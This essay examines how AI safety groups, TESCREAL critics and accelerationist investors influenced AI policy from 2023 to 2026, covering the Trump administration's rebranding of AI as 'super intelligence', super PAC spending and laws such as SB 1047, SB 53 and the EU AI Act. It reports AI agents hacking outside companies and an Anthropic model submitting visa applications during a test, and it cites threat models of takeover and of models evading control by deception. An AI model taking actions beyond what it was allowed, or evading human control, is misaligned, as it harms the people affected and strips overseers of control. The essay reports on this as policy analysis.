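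Her reading of Bostrom omits how strongly his reasoning favours caution. In a 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste", he calculated that colonising nearby galaxies one second sooner would allow more than 10²⁹ additional human lives. Despite the size of that figure, safety matters far more than speed on this reasoning. If those galaxies stay usable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1 per cent of the possible lives, about the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of extinction. Anyone who accepts this calculation should be willing to wait an extremely long time for a slightly safer start. Such a delay would defeat the hopes of someone like Max More, who wants AGI to arrive soon enough to save people now alive.

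The clearest test of safety advocates' present aims is whether they would accept a ban. Gleiberman wrote in April 2023 that effective altruists consider a halt wrong-headed, and quoted Soares, of Yudkowsky's institute, calling a future without AGI a tragedy comparable to extinction. But a few weeks earlier Yudkowsky had called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide shutdown of large training runs, and Soares now campaigns for one too. They still want superintelligence eventually, but the policy they want from governments for the next several decades is the opposite of what a movement using safety as cover would want. Gleiberman's thesis better fits the funders and founders who responded to the danger by building AI themselves.

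Gebru and Torres make a moral as well as a historical charge against the TESCREAL bundle. They connect it to twentieth-century eugenics through its interest in improving the human species, and argue that it swings between utopia and apocalypse as some religions do. *Whose Safety?*, published in November 2026, takes up both points and criticizes AI companies for writing their safety frameworks privately, without consulting the communities their systems affect. Hughes has answered that the TESCREAL thesis is a conspiracy theory that overlooks transhumanists on the left. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports the charge as one camp's criticism of another, and describes the groups behind the acronym as distinct but overlapping communities.

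The label also fits newer members poorly. Hinton and Bengio built their careers on neural networks and became publicly alarmed when the networks improved faster than they had expected. Neither needed to want a posthuman future to worry that AI could kill everyone alive. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts, many of whom held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, though he found more disagreement with such views than he had expected. The sample was small and the interviews were about strategy, so they don't show how many safety experts hope to upload their minds.

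*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises an objection by Gebru and Torres that does not depend on the movements' intellectual origins, which is that AGI has no defined use. Engineers can test a bridge or a drug against a stated purpose, but nobody can do that for a machine meant to do everything. Gebru and Torres would rather see researchers build systems for specific tasks. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, is on the other side of the TESCREAL debate but has since made much the same recommendation. He urges governments to prevent AGI and let companies build powerful but limited tools. DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded, lists a $665 million gift to Aguirre's organisation under TESCREAL donations.

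## Accelerationist investors and the Trump administration

Safety-focused communities reached officials through grants, fellowships and think tanks, while accelerationists reached them more directly. Wealthy investors adopted accelerationist slogans, raised money for Donald Trump in 2024, and then joined or advised his administration. In September 2026 Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a hoax, but a month later his task force told AI companies to report models that misbehaved.

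### From anonymous accounts to a manifesto

In July 2022 Guillaume Verdon and a writer known as bayeslord, both using pseudonyms, published e/acc's principles in an online newsletter. They started from a physics theory that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to organise itself into forms that use the energy up faster. They presented life, markets and AI as stages of this process, and told readers to stop fighting "the thermodynamic will of the universe". They judged a civilisation's success by how much energy it could harness.

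Even if the physics correctly describes what tends to happen, that is no reason to want it. A forest fire also uses up energy quickly. A civilisation of machines without people could use as much energy as one with people. Verdon and bayeslord accepted this, writing that e/acc had "no particular allegiance" to biological life.

The movement spread through jokes and online audio discussions. By 2023 Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, had put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles. That October Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", a long series of short declarations, many beginning "We believe". He named both e/acc pseudonyms among its "patron saints", along with Kurzweil, Nick Land and William Nordhaus, although Nordhaus is sceptical of the singularity. He wrote that a campaign had been demoralising society for sixty years under various names, including "existential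 risk".

Andreessen took the familiar argument that delay causes deaths further, calling deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented "a form of murder". About 60 million people die each year, so even if advanced AI ended all death on the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean 60 million deaths. Lowering the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point would save, on average, 1 per cent of the world's roughly 8 billion people, or 80 million. A year's delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it lowered that chance by more than three-quarters of a percentage point. Andreessen's conclusion holds only if the danger is close to zero or extra time does almost nothing to reduce it.

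Marc Andreessen probably did not get his outlook from e/acc. In a 2020 essay, two years before the movement began, he had already blamed America's troubles on its unwillingness to build. The movement's anonymous accounts gave him new vocabulary and a younger audience.

### What accelerationists kept of transhumanism

Verdon called his chip company Extropic, echoing Max More's Extropians. Andreessen borrowed more openly from Kurzweil, defining accelerationism as deliberately pushing technology forward to fulfil the Law of Accelerating Returns. Kurzweil had offered the law as a forecast, but Andreessen made fulfilling it a duty.

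Accelerationists also share the Extropians' dislike of the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. In 2004 More proposed a "proactionary principle" to replace it, but he still wanted people to weigh a technology's risks against what they would lose by giving it up. Andreessen listed the precautionary principle among his enemies and offered no similar way to weigh risks against benefits.

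E/acc dropped most of the personal programme, such as cryonics and uploading. Its 2022 principles concern the growth of civilisation as a whole and explicitly distinguish e/acc from transhumanism by its indifference to biology. Andreessen in turn left out that indifference. He insists in his manifesto that people will always be the masters of technology, a position that is much easier to present to politicians.

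Accelerationists in government later abandoned the idea of the singularity. In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off had proved wrong, because the leading companies' models were similar in capability. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Both still wanted AI to advance quickly, but partly because they thought a greater intelligence was not coming soon and so had less to fear, whereas Verdon had wanted speed because he believed one was coming.

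### From a podcast to the White House

Sacks and three other investors, David Friedberg, Chamath Palihapitiya and Jason Calacanis, started the *All-In* podcast in 2020. In June 2024 Sacks and Palihapitiya held a fundraiser for Trump at Sacks's house in San Francisco, and Trump appeared on the podcast two weeks later. Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, endorsed Trump in July. They complained about the Biden administration's approach to AI and cryptocurrency, but Andreessen called the administration's proposed tax on unrealised investment gains the final straw.

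That December, Trump named Sacks his "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency and made Krishnan a senior policy adviser. He also chose Scott Kupor, the managing partner of Andreessen's firm, to run the federal personnel office.

Sacks held the post for about a year. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes his approach as moving fast, removing regulation and treating China, rather than catastrophe, as the main threat. Sacks now co-chairs the president's science council, where Friedberg and Andreessen also sit. Brad Gerstner, a frequent guest host on the All-In podcast, helped conceive Trump's savings accounts for children, so the podcast's network reached well beyond AI. Unlike the others, Calacanis often criticises Trump on Iran and inflation.

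The best evidence that this access changed a decision comes from May 2026, when, unusually, an earlier version of a policy can be compared with a later one. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House enough that officials considered reviewing advanced models before their release. Sacks and industry leaders objected that a 90-day review was far too long and might let China catch up, and Trump weakened the plan. But companies that sell models were making the same objection as Sacks, so he may not have been the one who persuaded Trump. A spokesman told Basu that Trump listens to a variety of experts and that his open line to technology leaders has widened America's lead. In June the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) called Trump the "most forward leaning President on innovation" in the country's history.

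### Warnings and a hoax

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that company leaders Altman, Hassabis and Musk all called for slower development after AI agents hacked outside companies.

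The *All-In* hosts spent much of their next episode presenting the alarm over Coxon's warning as an organised campaign by "doomers". Three days later, on 14 September, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, paused his talk at the podcast's annual summit to take a call from Trump. Trump told him, "The robots will not be taking over," and the audience loudly approved. He also said, "The whole thing is a hoax." *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Trump also compared the fears on social media to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments.

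Officials then turned on effective altruism. A Pentagon account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the Pentagon's technology, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". Sacks accused groups linked to effective altruism of forming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that would handicap American companies. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes the administration casting effective altruists as the enemy.

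Some of September's hostility was left over from an earlier dispute with Anthropic. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had accused the company of hiding behind effective altruism's "sanctimonious rhetoric" when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. That dispute was about a contract and had little to do with human extinction.

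A memo that circulated in the White House the following week explicitly linked effective altruism to Anthropic. A political adviser to Trump who works outside the White House wrote it, Curi and Caputo report. The memo claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, its president, among the people who built the network. It accuses the movement of putting shrimp before families and "possible machine minds over Americans".

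The memo is partly right about the network, since effective altruists helped fund both AI safety research and Anthropic. But neither Amodei founded the movement, and both say they do not belong to it. The charge about machine minds is odd coming from accelerationists' allies. Some effective altruists do study whether AI systems could suffer, but it was the founders of e/acc who renounced any special loyalty to biological life.

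The officials' mockery did not obviously reduce public concern about AI. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and observes that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began. The resignations and hacking incidents could explain this growth as easily as a backlash against the officials' posts could.

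### A new name for artificial intelligence

On 22 September, days after Geoffrey Hinton had told senators that Congress had about a year to act, Trump told the UN General Assembly that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump promised to encourage the technology, rejected global control of it and said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins".

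The speech's wording is weak evidence of Bostrom's influence, because Trump had been looking for a new name for AI for over a year. In July 2025, at a Washington event that *All-In* helped to host, he said he disliked anything artificial and asked for somebody to change the name. He also seemed open to a term that didn't come from the futurists. After the UN speech he asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to the first.

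Trump signed the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), presents "super intelligence" as a replacement for "artificial intelligence". According to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026), agencies must use the new name in letters, press statements, websites and reports, but existing rules, contracts and grants may keep the old one. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the order as an effort to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in.

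The order defines super intelligence the same way American law already defines AI, as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals people have set. A program that ranks loan applications therefore counts as super intelligence. Bostrom uses the word for systems that might escape human control. The order's definition doesn't distinguish those systems from other AI, so officials who want to write about them have lost the usual word. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a better definition for Congress.

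On 6 October the Justice Department told its staff to use the new term, including in court filings "when appropriate". Two days later Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". Trump did not say what would happen to them, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*. Musk announced that his company's AI unit would become SpaceXSI, and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos agreed that "artificial" was not very flattering.

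### The Super Intelligence Force

When Trump signed the order, he hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had agreed to largely police themselves under a voluntary accord, which he called "morally binding". The document he posted online carried signatures from technology leaders including Musk, Huang and Dario Amodei, whom the memo had attacked a week earlier.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its four leaders:

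- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael of the Pentagon
- Scott Kupor, the personnel director from Andreessen's firm

*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and Trump said it would consult religious organisations and consumers as well as AI companies. None of the four leaders comes from the safety-focused communities.

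According to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026), the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. This gave the Force 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It also decided to commission a report on AI's risks. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the report's three subjects are cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

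The Force's first case suggests that "control" covers both the government's control over companies and people's control over machines. An Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, and the Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrections. Michael, who had called the ideology behind AI safety dystopian a month earlier, is now building a system for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other failures. A model taking real-world actions that its makers did not intend is a small example of alignment risk, regardless of what officials think of the people who first warned about it.

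Participants at the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The Force has asked the president's science advisers to write the risk report, presumably the council that Sacks co-chairs and Andreessen sits on. Both men have spent years arguing that such risks are exaggerated. If they recommended binding controls, that would be stronger evidence of a change of mind than anything in the charter.

### The money and the November elections

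Accelerationist investors had meanwhile tried to influence the makeup of the next Congress through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors. Sacks endorsed a midterm operation of more than $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who favoured tougher rules.

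Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has received large donations from Anthropic. Both networks have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. Several smaller groups also joined the contest, including the Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger regulation. Another, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, bought an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit.

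AI committees spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. They spent most of it before November, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Some coverage gives a larger figure, $250 million, because it includes spending by the cryptocurrency industry, which was about $170 million according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

The table gives the main AI spending in several races, mostly from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

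| Race | Committee and aim | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, against Alex Bores | Over $8.1 million | Bores lost |
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First, for Bores | About $15 million | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, for Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.1 million to $4.8 million | Graham lost |
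| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, for Laurie Buckhout in the Republican primary | $509,000 | Buckhout lost in November |
| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance, against Buckhout | $612,000 | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, against Gabe Evans (Republican) | $600,000 | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, for Rhett Marques in the Republican primary | $960,000 | Marques lost in November |
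| Nebraska Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts in the Republican primary | $263,000 | Ricketts won in November |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Just over $1 million | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Susan Collins (Republican) | $810,000 | Collins lost |

The New York primary in June drew by far the most money. Bores had co-written the state's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI, and Leading the Future wanted to defeat him as a warning to other legislators. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said the spending had helped "to elevate the issue of AI".

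After that the network became cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of campaign records summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that only 5 per cent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The network put most of its general-election money into safe seats. Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency committee, had done the same to build an impressive record of wins, a strategy that works as long as legislators fear the committee. Sledge also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware, which a watchdog group alleges broke disclosure rules. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

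The midterm results are weaker evidence against the industry's campaign to prevent regulation than Public First claimed when it called them a crushing blow. Most Republicans whom either side backed in the closest races lost, because Republicans did badly overall. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits part of their success to anger over data centres, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures. People usually object to data centres because of electricity, water and noise, so their votes don't show that they share Yudkowsky's fears, even though they helped politicians who favour regulating AI.

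### Ideology, money, China and votes

Accelerationist belief explains well what Trump's advisers wanted. Andreessen and Sacks opposed restraint on AI before they had any official role, and they kept opposing it when company leaders were asking to slow down. It explains Trump himself less well. He shows no interest in thermodynamics or accelerating returns, and in one month he called the danger from AI a hoax, praised a pact to manage it and set up a body to study it. Republicans had also opposed most new regulation of business long before e/acc existed.

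Investors' commercial interests point the same way. Andreessen's firm owns stakes in many AI companies, and Sacks kept hundreds of investments in companies tied to AI while in government, by the *New York Times*'s count, though he said he had followed the ethics rules. Huang sells chips to nearly every laboratory, so a general slowdown would cost him more than most. Forlini adds that officials feared a slowdown would bring down the stock market, which AI shares were supporting. But interests within the industry differ. Altman called for slower development while OpenAI's president was funding the campaign against regulation, and Anthropic funded the other side. Established laboratories can survive rules that would ruin a start-up, which may be one reason start-up investors object to them more.

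Officials usually cite rivalry with China as their reason, which is the familiar race argument. Some probably believe it, but the administration's record on chips is hard to reconcile with it. If Trump thought that whoever wins the race to superintelligence wins everything, he would have kept the best available chips from his only serious competitor. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Sacks has argued that such sales keep China dependent on American technology, which makes sense in a long commercial contest but not in a short race for a decisive lead.

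Electoral calculation fits the timing best. The campaign against effective altruism began seven weeks before the midterms, and an outside political adviser wrote its main memo. Ridiculing effective altruists gave Trump's supporters an unpopular elite to blame, while the accord and the Force let him tell worried voters that he was addressing their concerns. Incidents also forced him to act. Once AI agents were breaking into companies, a director of national intelligence had reason to want reports about them even if he knew nothing of Bostrom's ideas.

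These explanations can all be true of different people. The investors' influence probably explains Trump's first reaction, since he gave it by telephone to their own conference. That influence is a weaker explanation for what followed. The Force's report is due by February, three months after the election, so its recommendations on control of models will show whether it was meant to do more than reassure voters.

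## What the movements changed in AI law

Safety-focused groups have added more to AI law than accelerationists or the teachers of exponential technology, but most of their surviving provisions only require companies to disclose information. Governors and negotiators dropped the provisions that would have let a court or an official stop a dangerous model. Accelerationist investors helped defeat those provisions. In 2026, a president those investors had backed began holding models back without a statute.

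For each decision, it matters who proposed it, whose framing appears in the text, what else could explain it, and whether the outcome would have differed without the movement.

### Britain's taskforce and the Bletchley summit

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper that promised light regulation of AI and mentioned AGI only in passing. A month later the government announced a taskforce with £100 million to build Britain's own capability in large AI models and encourage their safe use. By September it had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce and was recruiting researchers to test other organisations' models for dangerous abilities.

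In May, Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and the government's summary of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. In June he appointed Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had warned in the *Financial Times* that April about a race to "God-like AI". His advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and the Center for AI Safety was one of the taskforce's first partners.

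The taskforce's change of purpose is strong evidence of influence, because the budget and the prime minister stayed the same while the people and the job changed. Influence is harder to establish for Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park that November. Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and of the European Union signed a declaration there warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that comes from the safety literature. But Sunak also wanted Britain to lead on something after Brexit, DeepMind was in London, and ChatGPT had made AI the obvious subject. Those motives explain why he held a summit better than they explain why he concentrated on the most advanced models when trade unions and campaigners were asking him to give more attention to jobs and discrimination.

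Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a team to study criminal misuse of AI and kept most of the programme that the safety-focused communities cared about. It went on studying loss of control and in July 2025 launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. It has no statutory powers, so companies' participation in its tests is voluntary. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

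### The EU's rules for models with systemic risk

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act regulated AI by use. A system that sorted job applications would face strict rules, but general-purpose models had no category of their own. The Future of Life Institute, which had begun lobbying in Brussels, argued that this left out the most important systems. EU governments started adding general-purpose AI to their draft in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT cannot be the only reason the law covers it.

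In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to include duties on the makers of "foundation models" in the EU's AI Act. In November France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules with codes of conduct, which would have suited the French start-up Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha. In December negotiators settled on two tiers of duties. Every maker of a general-purpose model must document it and have a policy on copyright. If a model poses "systemic risk", its maker must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act presumes such a risk when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model.

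The framing of the second tier came partly from the Bletchley declaration. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, repeats the declaration's phrase about control and alignment word for word, and mentions models that copy themselves. It also lists discrimination, disinformation and threats to democracy, risks that other campaigners had pushed to include. The safety movement's influence is clearer in the code of practice that experts wrote in 2025 to help companies comply. The code names loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted it.

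The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start fining companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that in June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 to support enforcement. Its members include Bengio, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of the effective altruist circle at Oxford.

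The EU would almost certainly have regulated large models after ChatGPT without the futurist movements, but it might well have stopped at rules on documentation and copyright. There is a moderately good case that safety groups influenced the second tier of rules, which applies to models with systemic risk.

### Biden's order and its repeal

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered many issues. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists privacy, algorithmic discrimination, competition and disruption to jobs among them. Most of the order told federal agencies what to do. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that the order placed only two main kinds of regulation on AI and cloud companies.

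Safety-focused groups had most wanted the order's reporting requirement. Under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to tell the government about the training, how they were protecting the model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. The order's definition of such a model included one that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". An official drafting ordinary technology policy in 2021 probably would not have written that clause.

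Matheny's claim that RAND's analyses had informed the order is consistent with the reporting rule, but the order had other sources too. Fifteen companies had already made voluntary promises to the White House about testing, and much of the order followed those promises. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to the president's worries. The safety communities probably influenced the content of the reporting rule, but Biden would have signed some order on AI without them.

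Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, according to NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. He had promised to cancel it at an Iowa rally in December 2023, six months before the fundraiser at Sacks's house, so the dates do not support crediting the investors who raised money for him in 2024. New presidents also normally revoke orders issued by a predecessor from the other party. The accelerationists may have had more influence on the order that Trump issued three days after the revocation, which made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (text reproduced by CustomsMobile).

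The federal AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration had founded days after his order, stayed open after the repeal. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. After Trump's order on the word "artificial", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The law firm expects the new Democratic majorities in Congress to ask how the center's mission has changed. Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026) reports that some experts consider the term "super intelligence" "more aspirational than accurate".

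### Drafting and opposing SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is the clearest case of a safety organisation helping to write legislation. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill in February 2024. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that propose it, help draft it and lobby for it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety; Encode Justice, a youth group concerned with AI; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group interested in who benefits from technology. The bill also provided for a public computing cluster, which had little to do with human extinction.

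The final version of California's SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. A developer had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from, for example, a biological weapon, a cyberattack on infrastructure, or a model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. If harm followed a violation, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation.

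No company or state agency had asked for these duties. Without the sponsors, Wiener might still have written an AI bill, since California had already passed many, but it probably wouldn't have been about catastrophes caused by the largest models.

Andreessen's firm campaigned against the bill, and Y Combinator organised a letter from start-ups opposing it. Both warned that developers could go to prison. The early text did require some statements to the state under penalty of perjury, but only a developer who knowingly lied would have committed a crime. Wiener accused the bill's opponents of spreading falsehoods. Start-ups were also far below the $100 million threshold. The worry about models with downloadable weights was more substantial, because a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded or know what they will do with them. Wiener narrowed the shutdown duty to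 copies under the developer's control, and made anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model responsible for the result.

Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that frontier safety was the federal government's responsibility, although Altman had asked Congress the year before for an agency to license powerful models. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, feared that it would hurt universities and open research.

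People on both sides had potential conflicts of interest. Li had founded a company with money from Andreessen's firm. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a business that tests AI models and might have gained from mandatory audits. He gave up his stake during the debate.

Anthropic, a company with deep roots in the safety-focused communities, obtained some of the largest concessions. In July it offered support if Wiener removed a proposed new regulator and stopped the state from punishing companies before harm occurred. In August Wiener dropped the regulator and the perjury provision, limited penalties before harm, and changed the standard of conduct from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company would have had to comply, said the decision was tough but supported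 the bill. Hinton and Bengio also supported it, and the legislature passed it by large margins at the end of August.

### The veto and what came after it

Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He wanted rules based on evidence and on where people used AI. He also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Earlier that month, he had told an audience that he worried about a chilling effect on open-source work.

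A year later to the day, Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's replacement bill. It applies to models above the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties fall only on companies with revenue above $500 million. SB 53 therefore also singles out the largest models, which suggests that this was not his main objection to the 2024 bill. The difference was in how much the law demanded of companies, as the table shows.

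| Provision | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted version | The same, for the largest developers |
| Ability to shut down a model | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No equivalent |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
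| Penalty | Up to 10% of training computing costs, 30% for a repeat | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

Opponents had attacked nearly every provision that disappeared, so their pressure probably explains the veto better than Newsom's stated reason does. But the accelerationist investors were only some of those opponents. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the most powerful Democrat in California's congressional delegation also wanted a veto, and Newsom might have vetoed the bill even if Andreessen had kept quiet.

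Between the two bills, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Li, one of SB 1047's best-known critics, was one of the group's three leaders. Its June 2025 report recommended publishing safety practices, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to match. Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project, another safety group, and Anthropic endorsed it.

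SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The safety groups' role in bringing it about is about as well documented as political influence gets. The law's effect on companies is less certain, because the leading developers had already promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and the EU's code went further. The main change for them is that they can now face financial penalties for breaking their promises.

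New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. Assemblyman Alex Bores, whom Leading the Future later spent millions to defeat, wrote it with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Bores has a degree in computer science and had worked in technology, so he needed less help than most legislators to understand the issue. Like SB 1047, the version that passed in June 2025 forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created a state office to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

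The idea of outside audits came back in Illinois. Transformer reports that by June 2026 legislators there had passed SB 315, a bill under which auditors check whether a company follows its own safety plan.

### Trump's order against state AI laws

Accelerationists and large AI companies wanted Congress to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. A second attempt, in the annual defence bill, also failed.

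On 11 December Trump acted alone, issuing an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a team to sue states and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. Three days earlier he had posted on social media that there must be "only One Rulebook" if America was to stay ahead, as quoted in National Law Review's *Trump’s December Surprise Takes Aim at State AI Laws* (2025). The Commerce Department had to list the most "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026, according to Mondaq. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) found that California had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, so it had the most to lose.

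A draft of the order, leaked in November, is unusually direct evidence that an official text reflected the thinking of one adviser, David Sacks. The draft attacked SB 53 by describing catastrophic risk as speculation, and it blamed the spread of such laws on people who used fear to gain control over regulation. Sacks had made almost the same accusation against Anthropic a month earlier. The order also assigned his office to draft a federal law to override the states, as Commersant reports.

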